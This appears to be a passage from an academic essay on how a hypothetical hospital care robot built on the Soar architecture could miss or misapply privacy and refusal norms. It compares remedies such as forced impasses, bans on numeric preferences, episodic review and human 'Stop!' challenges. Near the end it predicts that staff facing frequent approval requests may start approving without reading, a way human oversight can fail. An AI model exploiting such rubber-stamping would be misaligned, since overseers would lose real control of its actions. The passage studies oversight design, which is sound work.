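The experiments support the distinction between these agents. The one that protected its original task completed that task at a high rate while still rescuing others and respecting the norm. The agent that took the safe route to Sheila obeyed its only norm and still abandoned John, because a symbolic prohibition protects only what it covers. A care robot without a privacy norm would similarly disclose a refusal.

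Prohibitions are also rigid. If the designer prohibits disclosure without an exception for emergencies, the robot cannot call for help when the patient collapses. The constraint in the rescue simulation is more flexible, because the agent continues with its planned action if it finds no better one.

A second remedy is to forbid learned numbers from settling a choice between morally important actions. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, similarly bars language models from silently resolving conflicts between constraints while the system is running. The designers must settle each conflict in advance, or the system must refer it to a higher authority. This ban arguably should extend to Soar's numeric preferences, because a value of 0.61 against 0.60 can also settle a conflict without anyone noticing.

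To apply the ban in Soar, a designer could mark every operator that might disclose information or pressure a patient. Rules that create numeric preferences would then not apply to the marked operators. The ban would have to cover rules learned through chunking, because those can create numeric preferences too.

The robot would lose some useful learning. If experience showed that one way of reminding patients upsets them less than another, for instance, the robot could not use that experience to break a tie. The designer must also mark the right actions, including some that seem harmless. If the robot asks the nurse for a routine visit only after refusals, she will soon work out what the request means.

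### Creating a conflict on purpose

Laird and colleagues solved Robo-Soar's problem with the prism by forcing it to reconsider. After a failure, rules propose a dummy operator called "deliberate-impasse" and rank it as both better and worse than every other operator. Soar then reaches a conflict impasse at each decision, even if its other rules clearly favour one action.

In the substate, the robot disregards its ready-made evaluations, because they may be wrong. A person points out which features matter, here the angle between the gripper and the line along the top of the prism. The robot learns to rotate the gripper before approaching. Once the person indicates that the problem is fixed, the robot rejects the dummy operator and returns to its ordinary rules.

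The same method would stop the care robot when the privacy norm is missing or when learned scores favour notifying the nurse. It would work even with a single candidate, because the dummy operator would be a second option. It would fail if a rule required the action, since Soar checks required operators before it compares the others.

However, stopping does not give the care robot the norm it lacks. Robo-Soar succeeded because a person knew what was wrong. If the care robot reasons alone with the same rules, it may reach the same conclusion more slowly.

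Forced impasses also take time. Suppose a medicine round involves 200 decisions and each forced impasse takes 40 cycles of 50 milliseconds, or two seconds, to resolve. Stopping at every decision would add 400 seconds, or almost seven minutes, not counting time spent waiting for a person. Stopping only at two decisions that might disclose something would add four seconds. It would be better to force impasses only for marked actions, but the robot would then not stop to deliberate about an important action that nobody had marked.

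### Reviewing past actions and accepting challenges

A robot can also look for mistakes afterwards. Soar stores an episode at the end of each decision, and Laird reports that agents have used such memories to learn to choose operators better. The care robot could review the day's refusals each evening and check whether any patients later objected to what it had done.

This review could catch a mistake that caused no impasse, but only after the harm. It also depends on what the robot recorded. If the perception model labelled a refusal as "did not hear", the episode contains the same error, and a search for refusals will not find it. The memories also create a privacy problem, because they record in detail what patients refused and when.

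After the robot finds a mistake, it needs a safe way to correct it. IMPROV tries different plans in the real environment until one succeeds. That is acceptable for buttons, but a care robot should not try out different disclosures on its patients. IMPROV can also raise false alarms when its knowledge is correct but something unexpected happens. If a patient is upset because of bad news from home, the robot might change a good privacy rule.

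A person may notice the mistake before the agent does. In the version of IMPROV that accepts instruction, a person can say "Stop!" as the robot reaches for the green button. The agent then treats its current choice as an error and starts looking for another plan, although it had detected no problem using its own rules. The person can also suggest the right action or tell the agent to think about colour.

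The patient could challenge the care robot in the same way. If it reminds her again because it missed her refusal, she can say, "I already said no." This is probably the best remedy for the perception failure, because it gives the robot information it lacked. She can challenge a disclosure only if she knows about it, so the robot should tell her what it intends to do and wait for her answer before sending the message.

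Relying on people to object works only if they are paying attention, and some patients may be too ill or too frightened to speak up. The robot also needs to know whose objections count. A visitor might say "Stop!" to protect the patient's privacy, or to keep the nurse from learning about something the visitor did. It seems sensible to let almost anyone delay an irreversible action, but only the patient or authorised staff change the rule behind it.

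### Too many impasses

Most of these remedies make the robot stop to deliberate more often, which can also harm patients by delaying a dose too long. Wray and colleagues point out that a driver who has just been cut off cannot stop to consider every way the rules might apply.

Soar can also keep restarting the same deliberation. When a substate reaches lasting conclusions, Soar records which facts from higher states they depend on. If one of those facts changes, Soar deletes the substate and creates a new one, so that the agent does not keep working on an outdated problem. If the robot needs three seconds to compare its options but bases its reasoning on a heart-rate reading that changes every second, it may never finish. Soar does not learn from an impasse that ends this way, so the same thing can happen at the next refusal. The designer can reduce the risk by basing the reasoning on facts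 that change less often, such as how long the medicine can wait.

Asking people for help may work less well when most of the requests are easy. If the robot asks a member of staff about thirty refusals a day and only two are difficult, that person may start approving its suggestions without reading them. The hospital would then have records of staff approving decisions they had barely considered. This is a prediction, not a finding from the Soar experiments, but a hospital could test it by including some obviously bad suggestions during a trial and counting how many the staff approve.

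A time limit would prevent endless deliberation. If the robot gets no answer, leaving is again the better fallback unless the medicine is urgent. For the medicine that can wait thirty minutes, the hospital might give the robot ten minutes to consult the patient and then have it notify the nurse, while there is still time to give the dose. The nurse would sometimes learn of a refusal that the patient wanted kept private, so the hospital should tell patients about the rule in advance.
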